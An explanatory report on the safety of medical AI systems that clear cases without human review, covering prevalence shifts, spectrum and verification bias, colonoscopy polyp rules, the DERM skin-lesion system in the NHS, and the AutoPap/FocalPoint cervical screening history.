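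For infections, prevalence can change within weeks. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) lists season, geography and the way researchers select their samples among the common causes. A chest X-ray system set up in summer may receive far more pneumonia cases in winter or during an epidemic. If prevalence rose from 1% to 20%, the range cited earlier for chest X-rays, the system in the table would go from 0.8 to 20 misses per 1,000 released cases. With an unchanged threshold, a rise in prevalence makes releasing cases more dangerous, while a fall raises the NPV even though the system is no better.

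### Correcting the scores

If a programme knows both the old and the new prevalence, it can correct a calibrated score. Let π₁ be the prevalence where the developers calibrated the system and π₂ the prevalence where it will be used. Then

corrected odds = reported odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)].

Suppose a hospital takes a system calibrated at 0.8% prevalence and uses it at 5%. The multiplier is about 6.5, so a case with a reported risk of 1 in 10,000 has a true risk of about 1 in 1,500. To keep the risk of every released case below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would have to release only cases with a reported risk below about 1 in 65,000.

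A correction for lower prevalence reduces every score, so more cases fall below the release threshold, including abnormal ones. In the 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, the correction therefore reduced the review work but released many more of the patients who later died. If the scores are right, each released case still carries an acceptable risk. But sensitivity falls, so a programme that promised a certain sensitivity must check it again after the correction.

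The formula assumes that only the proportions of normal and abnormal cases have changed. Within each group, cases must look the same as before, including the mix of mild and severe disease among the abnormal ones. Bowel screening shows how this assumption can fail. In a pooled review cited by the European society, 7.1% of tiny polyps had advanced features among FIT-positive patients, compared with 1.5% among people who went straight to colonoscopy. That is nearly a fivefold difference, while the share of potentially precancerous polyps in the simulation only about doubled. The abnormal polyps in the two groups probably differ in kind as well as number, so a system's sensitivity may change too.

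### Tests of the correction

Researchers paid little attention to this problem until recently. Godau and colleagues examined 53 papers published between 2020 and early 2023 that used the same public image collections as their own study, and only one mentioned recalibration.

They then trained neural networks on 30 medical tasks, including X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs and images from inside the bowel. They tested each network first on a set with equal numbers in every class, and then on sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. As the class sizes became more unequal, the scores became less well calibrated, and decision thresholds tuned on the balanced set were no longer the best ones. For some tasks, accuracy on the balanced and unbalanced sets differed by up to 41 percentage points.

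Their remedy uses the same idea as the odds formula. It gives each class in the calibration data a weight equal to its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales and shifts the scores to fit the weighted data. It requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no newly labelled images. Calibration error stayed close to zero across the whole range, even when the researchers made the estimates slightly wrong, and the average penalty for the networks' decisions fell by 25%. The usual recalibration method, which rescales the scores without shifting them, was not enough.

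These results show that the correction works when its assumption is true, but not how often it is true. Godau and colleagues created each new population by drawing different proportions from a single pool of images, so the cases within each class necessarily looked alike across populations. The shifts were also mild by the standards of screening, where a prevalence of 0.8% means 124 normal cases for every abnormal one. Godau and colleagues consider a further test on real data from the new site indispensable.

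Three years later, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early esophageal cancer, still says that common development practice doesn't handle the problem well enough. It cites a revised workflow that Godau and colleagues published in 2025. Li and colleagues tried a conformal method designed for changes in prevalence and found that it performed poorly with their scan-based model.

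*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for detecting the shift automatically. The method compares the system's outputs and the features of the images with those from the original population, then uses the difference between the two comparisons to tell a change in prevalence from a change of scanner, for example. It correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. Screening would probably need many more images, because if the prevalence doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, 1,000 images would contain only eight additional abnormal cases.

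*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool that estimates a system's performance from unlabelled cases, but acknowledges that this is impossible in general without an assumption linking the old data to the new. It recommends manual review or more labelling whenever the estimated prevalence moves far from the original. For a release-or-defer system, that means having people read cases the system would otherwise have released.

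### The 90% rule for bowel polyps

Doctors who treat bowel disease have used an NPV threshold for more than a decade. During a colonoscopy they often find polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and others are harmless. Up to 60% of polyps measure 5 mm or less, and doctors usually remove them all and send them to a pathologist. If a doctor or an AI system could reliably recognise the harmless ones on the screen, doctors could leave those in the rectum and the neighbouring sigmoid colon in place. Leaving a polyp in place corresponds to releasing a case, and removing it for the pathologist corresponds to deferring one.

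In 2011 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) set a condition for this, that a technology reach an NPV of at least 90% for adenomas when the user is highly confident of the diagnosis. At that threshold, one in ten negative results can be wrong. This would be unacceptable in breast screening, but a missed tiny adenoma does much less harm. The European society estimates that about one tiny polyp in 3,000 contains cancer, and cites a Japanese series in which none of 508 untreated tiny adenomas became advanced during follow-up.

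*ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015) later reported that doctors using narrow-band imaging, a coloured light that makes surface patterns easier to see, met the condition, with a pooled NPV of 91% across 19 studies. The committee endorsed the practice for trained doctors who were confident of the diagnosis. But the NPV for individual groups of polyps ranged from 62% to 100%. The committee looked for explanations in the type of hospital and the doctor's experience and confidence. It did not divide the studies by prevalence, although the share of adenomas among the polyps ranged from 18% to 88%.

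That range is wide enough to determine whether a reader passes. If 18% of polyps are adenomas, a reader with a specificity of 80% can pass while missing four adenomas in ten (a sensitivity of 60%). The same reader would need a sensitivity of almost 99% if 88% of polyps were adenomas.

The European society replaced the NPV condition with a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%, for both doctors and AI systems. The society said it did so because the American criteria were hard to use in daily practice, but the change also means that whether a reader passes no longer depends on local prevalence. In the society's simulation, a reader who correctly identified 90% of adenomas and 80% of harmless polyps would have an NPV of 92.6% among people invited directly to colonoscopy and 83.1% among FIT-positive patients, so the reader would meet the American NPV condition only in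 the first group.

The European standard has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't limit the number of misses. That reader would leave 26 potentially precancerous polyps per 1,000 people in the first group and 37 in the second. A sensible rule for a release system would require a minimum sensitivity and cap the misses per 1,000 releases, calculated at the local prevalence.

### The same AI system, passing and failing

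Two studies of GI Genius, an AI system sold by Medtronic, show how much prevalence matters. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system without human input at four Danish centres and compares the results with an earlier study's. In the table, the earlier study's prevalence and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

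| | Earlier study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 93% |
| Specificity | 93% | 33% |
| Adenomas among the polyps | about 11% | 62.5% |
| NPV | 97.6% | 74% |
| NPV if every polyp stayed in place | about 89% | 37.5% |
| NPV at the other study's prevalence | about 76% | about 97% |

The system that missed 18% of adenomas passed the American test easily, and the one that missed 7% failed it. If the two studies had swapped populations while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, their NPVs would have nearly swapped too. With its Danish sensitivity and specificity, the system would pass wherever adenomas made up at most about 35% of polyps, roughly their share among people invited directly to colonoscopy.

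The system still wouldn't be much use there. Its specificity is 33%, so it sends two-thirds of harmless polyps for removal, which the NPV barely reflects. Of the 221 tiny polyps in the lower bowel, it would have left only 31 in place, and eight of those were adenomas. With so few polyps left in place, the true NPV could plausibly be between 55% and 88%. Lagström and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for this use.

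Prevalence also depends on what counts as abnormal. The Danish study classed sessile serrated lesions, a flat kind of polyp, as harmless unless they contained precancerous cells. Across the whole bowel, the system labelled 78 polyps as non-adenomas and was right about 64, but 34 of those were serrated lesions. The European society notes growing concern that such lesions can become cancer. If those 34 counted as abnormal, the NPV would fall from 82% to 38%, even though the system's answers would be the same.

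*Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2024) combined nine studies of AI working alone and found a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 88.9%. The sensitivity falls just short of the European standard, but AI with this accuracy would pass the American test wherever adenomas make up less than about 44% of polyps. In four studies that compared doctors with and without AI advice, the advice made no clear difference to how many harmless polyps doctors would leave in place or how many abnormal ones they would leave by mistake.

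Randomised trials have not settled this question. *Author commentary on Megan Oleksiw et al* (2026) describes a later analysis of trial data in which doctors using AI met the 90% NPV condition for lower-bowel polyps of up to 10 mm. A trial by Djinbachian and colleagues, reported by MDedge, assigned 467 patients to diagnosis either by AI alone or by doctors using AI. The trial's main outcome was accuracy, which also changes with prevalence because it averages sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of abnormal and normal polyps.

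Professional guidance remains cautious. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* accepts AI as a way to characterise polyps but does not consider it ready to decide whether a doctor should remove one. About 70% of the experts fully agreed with that position, and another 26% agreed to a lesser degree. In June 2026, ASGE (2026) opened a consultation on new AI guidance, but the guidance covers software that finds polyps, not the decision to leave them in place.

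## Do results from one group of patients hold for another?

The NPV formula assumes that a system's sensitivity stays the same from clinic to clinic. Doctors often learn it that way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" and sets the exceptions aside as an advanced topic.

But sensitivity is an average over all the abnormal cases in a test, and some are much easier to detect than others. The same software will have lower sensitivity where difficult cases are more common. Spectrum bias is the error that arises when the mix of mild, severe and unusual cases in a test differs from the mix in use.

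In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein described how such problems had misled doctors about two blood tests, the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both tests at first and later disappointed. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought researchers might have prevented this by including a broad range of people, both with and without the disease, and by establishing the true diagnosis independently of the test result.

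### How much accuracy varies

In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) reanalysed 23 of the meta-analyses in 28 systematic reviews of diagnostic tests. They tested whether sensitivity or specificity changed with disease prevalence across the studies pooled in each meta-analysis. In eight of the 23 (35%), at least one of the two showed a statistically significant change. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity followed no consistent pattern.

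For a release-or-defer system, a change in specificity mainly affects the workload. Sensitivity may also change, but prevalence alone could not predict in which direction, so there is no general formula for correcting it. Leeflang and colleagues suspect that the mix of patients usually drives both prevalence and accuracy, and they advise clinicians to look for studies with a prevalence close to their own.

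*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models one such mechanism. In the model, people count as ill once an underlying quantity passes a threshold. In groups where the average of that quantity is lower, fewer people are ill, and those who are tend to be just over the threshold. As prevalence falls, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, and both vary by about 30%. A test that specialists developed on suspected cases in hospital will therefore typically miss a larger share of disease when general practitioners (GPs) use it for screening.

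### Why the released cases suffer most

Suppose a system correctly defers 99% of obvious disease and 80% of subtle disease. Its developers test it in a hospital, where nine in ten abnormal cases are obvious. A screening programme then buys it, but only three in ten of the programme's abnormal cases are obvious. The table shows what happens to every 1,000 abnormal cases.

| | Hospital | Screening |
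|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 900 | 300 |
| Subtle cases | 100 | 700 |
| Obvious cases released | 9 | 3 |
| Subtle cases released | 20 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 97.1% | 85.7% |

The fall of 11 percentage points means the system now releases 143 abnormal cases in every 1,000, almost five times the 29 it released in the hospital.

Suppose the programme screens 100,000 women with a prevalence of 0.8% and releases 60% of the healthy ones. Based on the hospital's sensitivity, it would expect to miss 23 cancers, but it would actually miss 114, 112 of them subtle. The NPV would drop only from 99.96% to 99.81%, so it would hardly reveal the problem. The negative likelihood ratio would change much more. A release would divide the odds of disease by about 21 in the hospital but by only about four in screening.

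Human readers would miss some of those 112 cancers too, so the loss compared with current practice would be smaller than 112. But many early cancers are subtle, and screening is meant to find cancer early.

### How study design inflates accuracy

Researchers can create the same error through their choice of test cases. Because abnormal cases are rare in screening, researchers often enrich a test set with cases from an archive. This does not change sensitivity if the added cases are typical, but archived cases are ones that somebody has already diagnosed. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that researchers who sample sick and healthy people separately tend to select people whose condition is unusually clear-cut. An enriched set of cervical slides may therefore be easier to classify than routine slides.

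Leaving out poor images has a similar effect. Begg and McNeil (1988) list the omission of uninterpretable results among the main biases in studies of radiology tests. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with cancer, ten have blurred mammograms. If a system defers 86 of the 90 cancers on clear images and five of the ten on blurred ones, its sensitivity is 91%. Discarding the blurred images raises the figure to 96%, which is fair only if the programme sends every blurred image to a human reader.

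Some researchers also remove cases on which experts disagree, because those cases have no agreed answer to test against. They are probably hard for software too, so removing them makes the test easier.

Verification bias arises when people who test negative get a weaker check than those who test positive. Doctors rarely take a biopsy from someone whose result looks normal, so a missed cancer is counted only if it is found some other way. Suppose a system defers 80 of 100 cancers and releases 20, and only eight of those 20 are found during follow-up. The researchers then know of 88 cancers and report a sensitivity of 91%, though the true figure is 80%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* models a screening trial and gives a similar overestimate, 12% to 14% of the true sensitivity. Relying on human readers as the only check has a similar effect, as in the nationwide German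 mammography study.

### DERM in the NHS

All these problems matter for DERM, a skin-lesion system that can already discharge patients in England's National Health Service (NHS). Skin Analytics developed it for people whose GP has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion using a smartphone and a magnifying dermoscopic lens. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign, choosing the most serious if several are plausible. If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's involvement. Otherwise, the case goes to a dermatologist.

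*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts already use DERM. All 18 trusts in South East England were due to start using it from autumn 2026, extending it to another nine million people.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Two of the main sources were trials. DERM-003 compared DERM with dermatologists who saw patients in person, and *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compared it with dermatologists who worked from photographs. A third source, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and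 colleagues, 2023), followed two versions of DERM in routine use at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk.

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity for cancer |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM-003: dermatologists, in person | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| Marsden and colleagues: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Marsden and colleagues: dermatologists, from photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Thomas and colleagues: version A | 96.0–99.3% | 33–45% |
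| Thomas and colleagues: version B | 98.9–100% | 61–65% |

DERM's sensitivity is consistently high. Its specificity ranges from 33% to 73%, partly because the studies used different versions and thresholds. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither trial tested whether the two were equivalent. The trial by Marsden and colleagues included so few cancers that DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 85%.

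The miss rate among released patients is less settled. Skin Analytics' monitoring data, as Stanciuc reports them, suggest that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer, or wrong about once in 200 releases. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, the independent assessment for NICE by Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, cites trial data in which DERM would discharge about half of all patients. About 1% of all patients, or roughly one in 50 of those discharged, would go home with a cancer. Most of these cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and seldom spread. The two estimates may come from different patients, software versions and ways of confirming the diagnosis, so both could be correct. A trust cannot predict its own miss rate from either one.

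### Unassessed and unconfirmed lesions

At the two hospitals, DERM assessed 10,925 of 14,500 cases. In a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected that Thomas and colleagues had not broken down the other 24.7%, which might have included the ambiguous cases. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) then gave the reasons in *Response*.

| Reason DERM did not assess the case | Cases |
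|---|---|
| Lesion too large for the lens | 786 |
| Open or ulcerated lesion | 693 |
| Hair, tattoos or scars | 588 |
| Network or image quality problems | 498 |
| Nails, mucosal surfaces, palms or soles | 435 |
| Several reasons | 403 |
| No dermoscopic image possible | 153 |
| Earlier biopsy at the same place, or genital location | 19 |

Thomas and colleagues argue that leaving these lesions out of the study is not selection bias, because DERM's approved use also excludes them and sends them to a dermatologist. This is a good answer if every hospital applies the exclusions in the same way. But they report that staff excluded 26% of cases in Birmingham and 16% in West Suffolk, including 5.4% and 1.7% respectively for being open or ulcerated. These differences may reflect the patients, the staff's judgement, or both. A trust whose staff applied the exclusions less strictly would be releasing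 patients with kinds of lesion that the study left out.

Anderson and colleagues also noticed that recorded cancers fell sharply when version B replaced version A, from 15.9% to 8.0% of cases in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. They suspected that many of the later patients were still waiting for a biopsy result. Thomas and colleagues agreed that delays probably explained the drop and that more missed cancers might emerge. Delay inflates sensitivity if doctors confirm missed cancers later than detected ones. They probably do, because a lesion that looks harmless is likely to wait longer for a biopsy than one that looks like melanoma. Version B's near-perfect results come from this later period, when biopsy results were less complete.

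The commentary's third objection was that the study left atypical naevi, moles that are hard to distinguish from melanoma, out of its figure for benign lesions. In Birmingham, version B had a specificity of 73.4% for the remaining benign lesions, but it classed only 78 of the 193 atypical naevi (40.4%) as non-malignant. Including the atypical naevi would have lowered overall specificity to between 66% and 70%, depending on how many of the 78 DERM would have released. This modest correction affects workload more than safety.

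Verification is a more serious weakness. A dermatologist working for Skin Analytics reviewed all 3,344 cases that DERM had marked for discharge and overturned 1,317 (39%). Hospital doctors found 12 cancers among the overturned cases. All 12 came from version A, or one in 130 of the cases it had marked for discharge. The doctors found none among the 1,783 cases that version B had marked for discharge.

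When the reviewer agreed with DERM, the patient went home without a biopsy, and a dermatologist's opinion was enough to classify the lesion as benign. Thomas and colleagues estimate that dermatologists working from photographs wrongly clear about one cancer in 20. They looked for discharged patients who had returned with cancer and found none from either version. But some patients may have gone to another hospital or not yet noticed a change. The 12 cancers are therefore a minimum, and version B may have released some cancers despite its count of zero.

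### When nobody recognises an excluded case

The usual remedy for spectrum bias is a written list of who and what a system may assess. DERM may assess adults with one to three suspicious lesions, each no more than 15 mm across. Besides the exclusions in the table, its list rules out rashes, infections and images taken without a dermoscope. Such a list limits the safety claim to cases like those in the tests, and the rest go to a person.

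An exclusion works only if somebody recognises the excluded case before the software assesses it. At the two hospitals, the photographer or healthcare assistant had to do this. Size and location are easy to check, but other exclusions require knowing the patient's medical history or judging what the lesion is, which is partly what the assessment is meant to establish.

Thomas and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which Version A labelled two deposits of melanoma under the skin as benign. The skin above them looked unchanged, so the photograph could not show the disease. A panel later decided that neither lesion had been suitable for the service, but the staff had accepted both. A panel that reclassifies a miss as ineligible may be right about the software's intended use, but the patient still received a wrong result. A safety case should therefore count misses among all the cases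 that reach the software, including unsuitable ones.

DERM has also processed images taken with unapproved equipment. A routine audit found a small number of photographs that staff had taken with an unapproved lens.

The two deposits were among 19 rare cancers in the study. Version A labelled 13 of its 16 rare cancers (81%) as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, whereas it recognised 97% of all confirmed cancers as malignant. The third rare cancer it released was a lymphoma that had visibly changed the skin. Version B correctly flagged all three of its rare cancers. There are too few cases for a firm estimate, but the results are what we would expect from spectrum bias.

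A separate experiment shows the same danger in a system other than DERM. Clinical Services Journal's *Consumer apps failing to correctly detect skin cancers* describes a test of two systems on 116 images that included two rare, fast-growing skin cancers, Merkel cell carcinoma and amelanotic melanoma. The system sold directly to consumers classed some of these cancers as low-risk.

### Evidence for darker skin

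People with black or brown skin seldom get skin cancer, and fewer than 0.5% of UK diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. DERM-003 included nobody with black skin, and only 1% of patients in the trial by Marsden and colleagues had black skin. The Birmingham and West Suffolk study had confirmed outcomes for 94 lesions on the two darkest of the six standard skin types. One was a basal cell carcinoma, one was a very early cancer confined to the top layer of skin, and one was precancerous. DERM referred all three, which is reassuring, but three lesions are too few to give a reliable estimate of sensitivity. Staff in Birmingham also did not record skin type for 63% of the lesions that version A assessed, so the study could not have fully compared the groups even with more cancers.

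NICE notes that newer company data show no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but considers the dataset too small to rely on.

The list of exclusions makes this harder to resolve. Melanoma in people with dark skin occurs most often on the palms and soles and under the nails, where DERM is not permitted to assess lesions. If staff apply the exclusion, it protects these patients from an untested use of the software. But these patients also benefit less from faster triage, and years of routine use will produce little evidence about the melanomas they are most likely to have.

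### NICE's conditions

In August 2024, NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. NHS England and Skin Analytics objected, according to the comments collected in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*. They argued that about a third or more of serious skin cancers were on non-urgent waiting lists, where patients were coming to harm, and that releasing benign cases would free dermatologists to see those patients sooner. This argument belongs in a safety case, because not everyone would be examined promptly even if no cases were released. But it depends on the freed time reaching those patients, and NICE found it unclear whether it would.

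The final guidance of May 2025 allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. It sets out several precautions:

- A healthcare professional should review the lesions of people with black or brown skin.
- Services should monitor DERM's accuracy regularly.
- They should add protocols where necessary, such as national governance arrangements or further professional review.

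NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent. It also suggests that each new site consider starting with a second reading by a human and move to autonomous use once the site is confident in its own practice. This is a sensible response to spectrum bias because it tests the system on local patients, photographers and cameras. However, the test is weaker because the second readers' decisions are also the main evidence of who had cancer.

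Hospitals do not have to follow these precautions. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells trusts that NICE's recommendations on risk are "guidance only", which they can consider locally. A safety case that relies on human review for patients with darker skin therefore needs evidence that the trust provides it.

In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), NICE asks for data on autonomous use as well as use with human review, and mentions England's national cancer registry as a possible source. Linking released patients' records to the registry would reduce verification bias, because it could reveal later cancers wherever doctors diagnosed them. In March 2026, NICE decided that comparing DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists using photographs was no longer essential evidence, only supporting evidence. Evidence of accuracy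 in the two darkest skin types is still essential.

Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero had gained certification for autonomous use on a standard smartphone. The studies in Birmingham and West Suffolk excluded images taken without a dermoscope, so their results do not show how well a system works on ordinary phone photographs. Even the model of phone can matter, as the type of mammogram can in breast screening. In DERM-003, where every phone had a dermoscopic lens, DERM correctly identified 39% of benign lesions photographed with an iPhone 6s, 44% with an iPhone 11 and 48% with a Samsung, according to NICE's committee papers.

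## What happened in the first programmes that let machines clear cases alone?

Machines first cleared cases alone in cervical screening, long before deep learning. From 1998, laboratories in the United States could report some slides as normal without anyone looking at them. Scotland began clearing retinal photographs in a similar way in about 2011.

### How AutoPap sorted slides

In cervical screening at the time, a doctor or nurse collected cells from the cervix and a laboratory put them on a glass slide. A cytoscreener, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, then searched the whole slide under a microscope. The American company NeoPath built AutoPap to automate the search. Later owners renamed the machine FocalPoint.

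*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes how the machine works. It scans each slide at several magnifications and scores every field of view on the appearance of its single cells, cell groups and thick clusters. It combines those scores into one number from 0 to 1, which ranks the slide by how likely it is to contain a significant abnormality. If the number is below the release threshold, the laboratory can report the slide as negative and file it without a person reading it.

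People read all the other slides. According to AACC's *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*, the machine divides those slides into five risk groups, so the person reading a slide knows how suspicious it is. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* lists two further outcomes, "rerun" and "process review", so the machine did not have to call every slide either suspicious or clear.

The safety of letting a machine clear slides alone depends on how far above the cutoff it ranks slides with serious disease. Pantanowitz and colleagues cite two encouraging early studies that sorted the remaining slides into five risk groups. High-grade abnormalities fell in the top three groups in the 1999 study, and all of them fell in the top two in the 2002 study. Cleared slides rank below all five groups, so there would be a wide margin between them and serious disease if other laboratories got the same result.

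### The 1998 approval

In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved NeoPath's AutoPap only for rechecking Pap smear slides that people had already read. NeoPath then applied to use it for clearing slides. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides, according to a later *In Brief*. The panel then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions (The Gray Sheet, *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*).

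FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for May 1998* (1998) gives the terms of the approval, dated 5 May:

- The machine may mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.
- It must also select at least 15% of successfully processed slides for a second manual review.
- Laboratories may use it only on conventional smears, and not on slides they have designated "high risk".
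- It is intended to detect two types of cancer, squamous carcinoma and adenocarcinoma, and their usual precursors.

The 25% limits the release rate but not the miss rate.

The requirement for a second reading matters as much as the permission to clear slides without one. US rules already required laboratories to reread a random 10% of negative slides, so every 1,000 slides took nearly 1,100 readings. With AutoPap, people would read 750 slides once and reread at least 150, for a total of about 900 readings. That saves about 18% of readings rather than 25%, but using the machine's scores to choose which slides to reread should catch more errors than choosing them at random.

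Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that in a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with current practice. Releasing slides without human review cannot find extra disease, so the reduction in missed disease must have come from the slides people read, helped by the ranking and the targeted second review. The study therefore supports using release, ranking and second review together, and a laboratory that adopted only the release would not get the same benefit.

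### The MAVARIC trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a large British trial, later measured the release separately. It collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009 and included 72,837 in the study. It randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading alone and 48,271 to both manual and machine-assisted reading. The cytoscreeners who read slides by hand did not know which group a slide belonged to.

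When the two readings disagreed, the worse result determined the woman's care. Women with high-grade abnormalities went for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Those with low-grade abnormalities first had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The main outcome was CIN2+, which means cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Doctors found it in 707 women (1.5%) in the group with two readings.

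The trial used two machines, but only FocalPoint could clear slides alone, so the results on clearing slides come only from the FocalPoint slides. The other machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, selects parts of each slide for a person to view, and its manufacturer still requires the person to view them on every slide (Hologic, 2021).

FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review, and these contained 3.1% of the detected CIN2+. If CIN2+ was as common among FocalPoint's slides as in the whole group, about one in 480 cleared slides came from a woman with CIN2+, compared with one in 68 of all slides.

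The result was better still when Kitchener and colleagues restricted release to routine screening samples. The system would then have missed less than 1% of CIN2+. They had added some samples from colposcopy clinics to increase the number of abnormal slides, and at least two-thirds of the missed disease must therefore have been in the other samples. Spectrum bias often makes a system look better on clinic patients than it would in screening, but here it made the system look worse. The finding supports FDA's decision to exclude "high risk" slides.

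Women with two negative readings returned to routine screening, so the trial did not count disease that both readings missed. This matters less for comparing release with manual reading, because manual reading missed the same disease.

### Why clearing slides lost less disease than assisting readers

Machine-assisted reading did worse than expected. It was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for CIN2+, a drop of 6.3 percentage points, and 5% less sensitive for the more severe CIN3+. Its specificity was 0.6% higher, a difference Kitchener and colleagues considered clinically unimportant.

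| | Clearing the lowest-ranked slides | Machine-assisted reading |
|---|---|---|
| CIN2+ missed | 3.1% of detected cases, or under 1% in routine samples | 8% relative to manual reading |
| Work saved | 22% of slides | About 40% of the reading time per slide |
| Money saved per case missed | About £2,500 | About £5,000 |

The 40% follows from the trial's estimate that assisted readers got through 60% to 80% more slides a day.

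In most of the cases that assisted reading missed, the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells, but the reader failed to recognise them. Many were low-grade abnormalities that, if recognised, would have led through an HPV test to the discovery of more serious disease. The weak point was therefore human judgement of subtle cells, which assisted reading relied on for difficult and easy slides alike. The machine could clear slides without identifying the abnormal cells or showing them to anyone, as long as it kept abnormal slides out of the bottom fifth of its ranking.

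Changes in the work may also have contributed. The cytoscreeners generally found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read by hand. But several earlier studies of the ThinPrep system, listed by Pantanowitz and colleagues, found that assistance increased sensitivity, and some found that it improved job satisfaction. MAVARIC deserves considerable weight because it compared both methods on the same slides in a working laboratory, but it used only one laboratory, whose staff may not have been typical.

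The comparison is also less one-sided than the percentages suggest, because clearing involved far fewer slides and so had fewer chances to miss disease. When the trial counted all samples, clearing saved only about £2,500 for each case of CIN2+ it missed that manual reading would have found. A health service willing to pay more than that for an extra case should have kept reading the slides, and manual screening already cost about £2,800 per case found. The argument for clearing rests mainly on routine samples, where clearing would have missed less than a third as much disease and presumably saved several times more per missed case.

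Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting assisted reading, but concluded that release was very reliable and could save staff time. They thought release would still save time if people rapidly checked some of the cleared slides.

### What became of the method

LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (July 2011) reported an announcement by Source BioScience, the British supplier, that the NHS screening programme had approved FocalPoint's release function based on the trial. England and Wales carried out more than 3.6 million tests a year, so at the 25% limit the machine could have cleared about 900,000 a year.

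A change in the screening test then removed most of the need for machines to clear slides. By the end of 2019, England had switched to testing every sample for HPV first, and laboratories now examine the cells only if they find the virus. This eliminated most of the easy slides, and the remaining ones come from women at much higher risk. In MAVARIC, the odds of disease among the slides FocalPoint cleared were about a seventh of the odds among all its samples. If 10% of HPV-positive women had CIN2+, and the machine performed equally well on their slides, about one cleared slide in 66 would come from a woman with CIN2+. The evidence that justified release in 2011 would not justify it for these women.

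Elsewhere the machine remained in use. FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2018) counted 1,063 FocalPoint machines and review stations, distributed in the US and seven other countries, not including Britain. *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler Refurbished*, an entry in the US device database AccessGUDID, still lists that model as on sale. But FDA describes a newer product, Hologic's Genius system, which applies AI to digital images of cervical slides, as a tool to assist human review.

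### Retinal screening in Scotland

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to find it in time for treatment. In Scotland before automation, local centres took the photographs and sent them to one of nine regional centres, where people graded them at up to three levels (Ophthalmology Times, *Manual vs. automated*, 2008).

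The Scottish software, iGradingM, takes over part of the first level. It checks whether an image is good enough to grade, then looks for two of the earliest signs of retinopathy, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and small dot-shaped bleeds. If it finds either, or if the image is poor, a person grades the case. Otherwise the software reports no disease. It does not have to assess how severe the disease is or whether the patient needs treatment.

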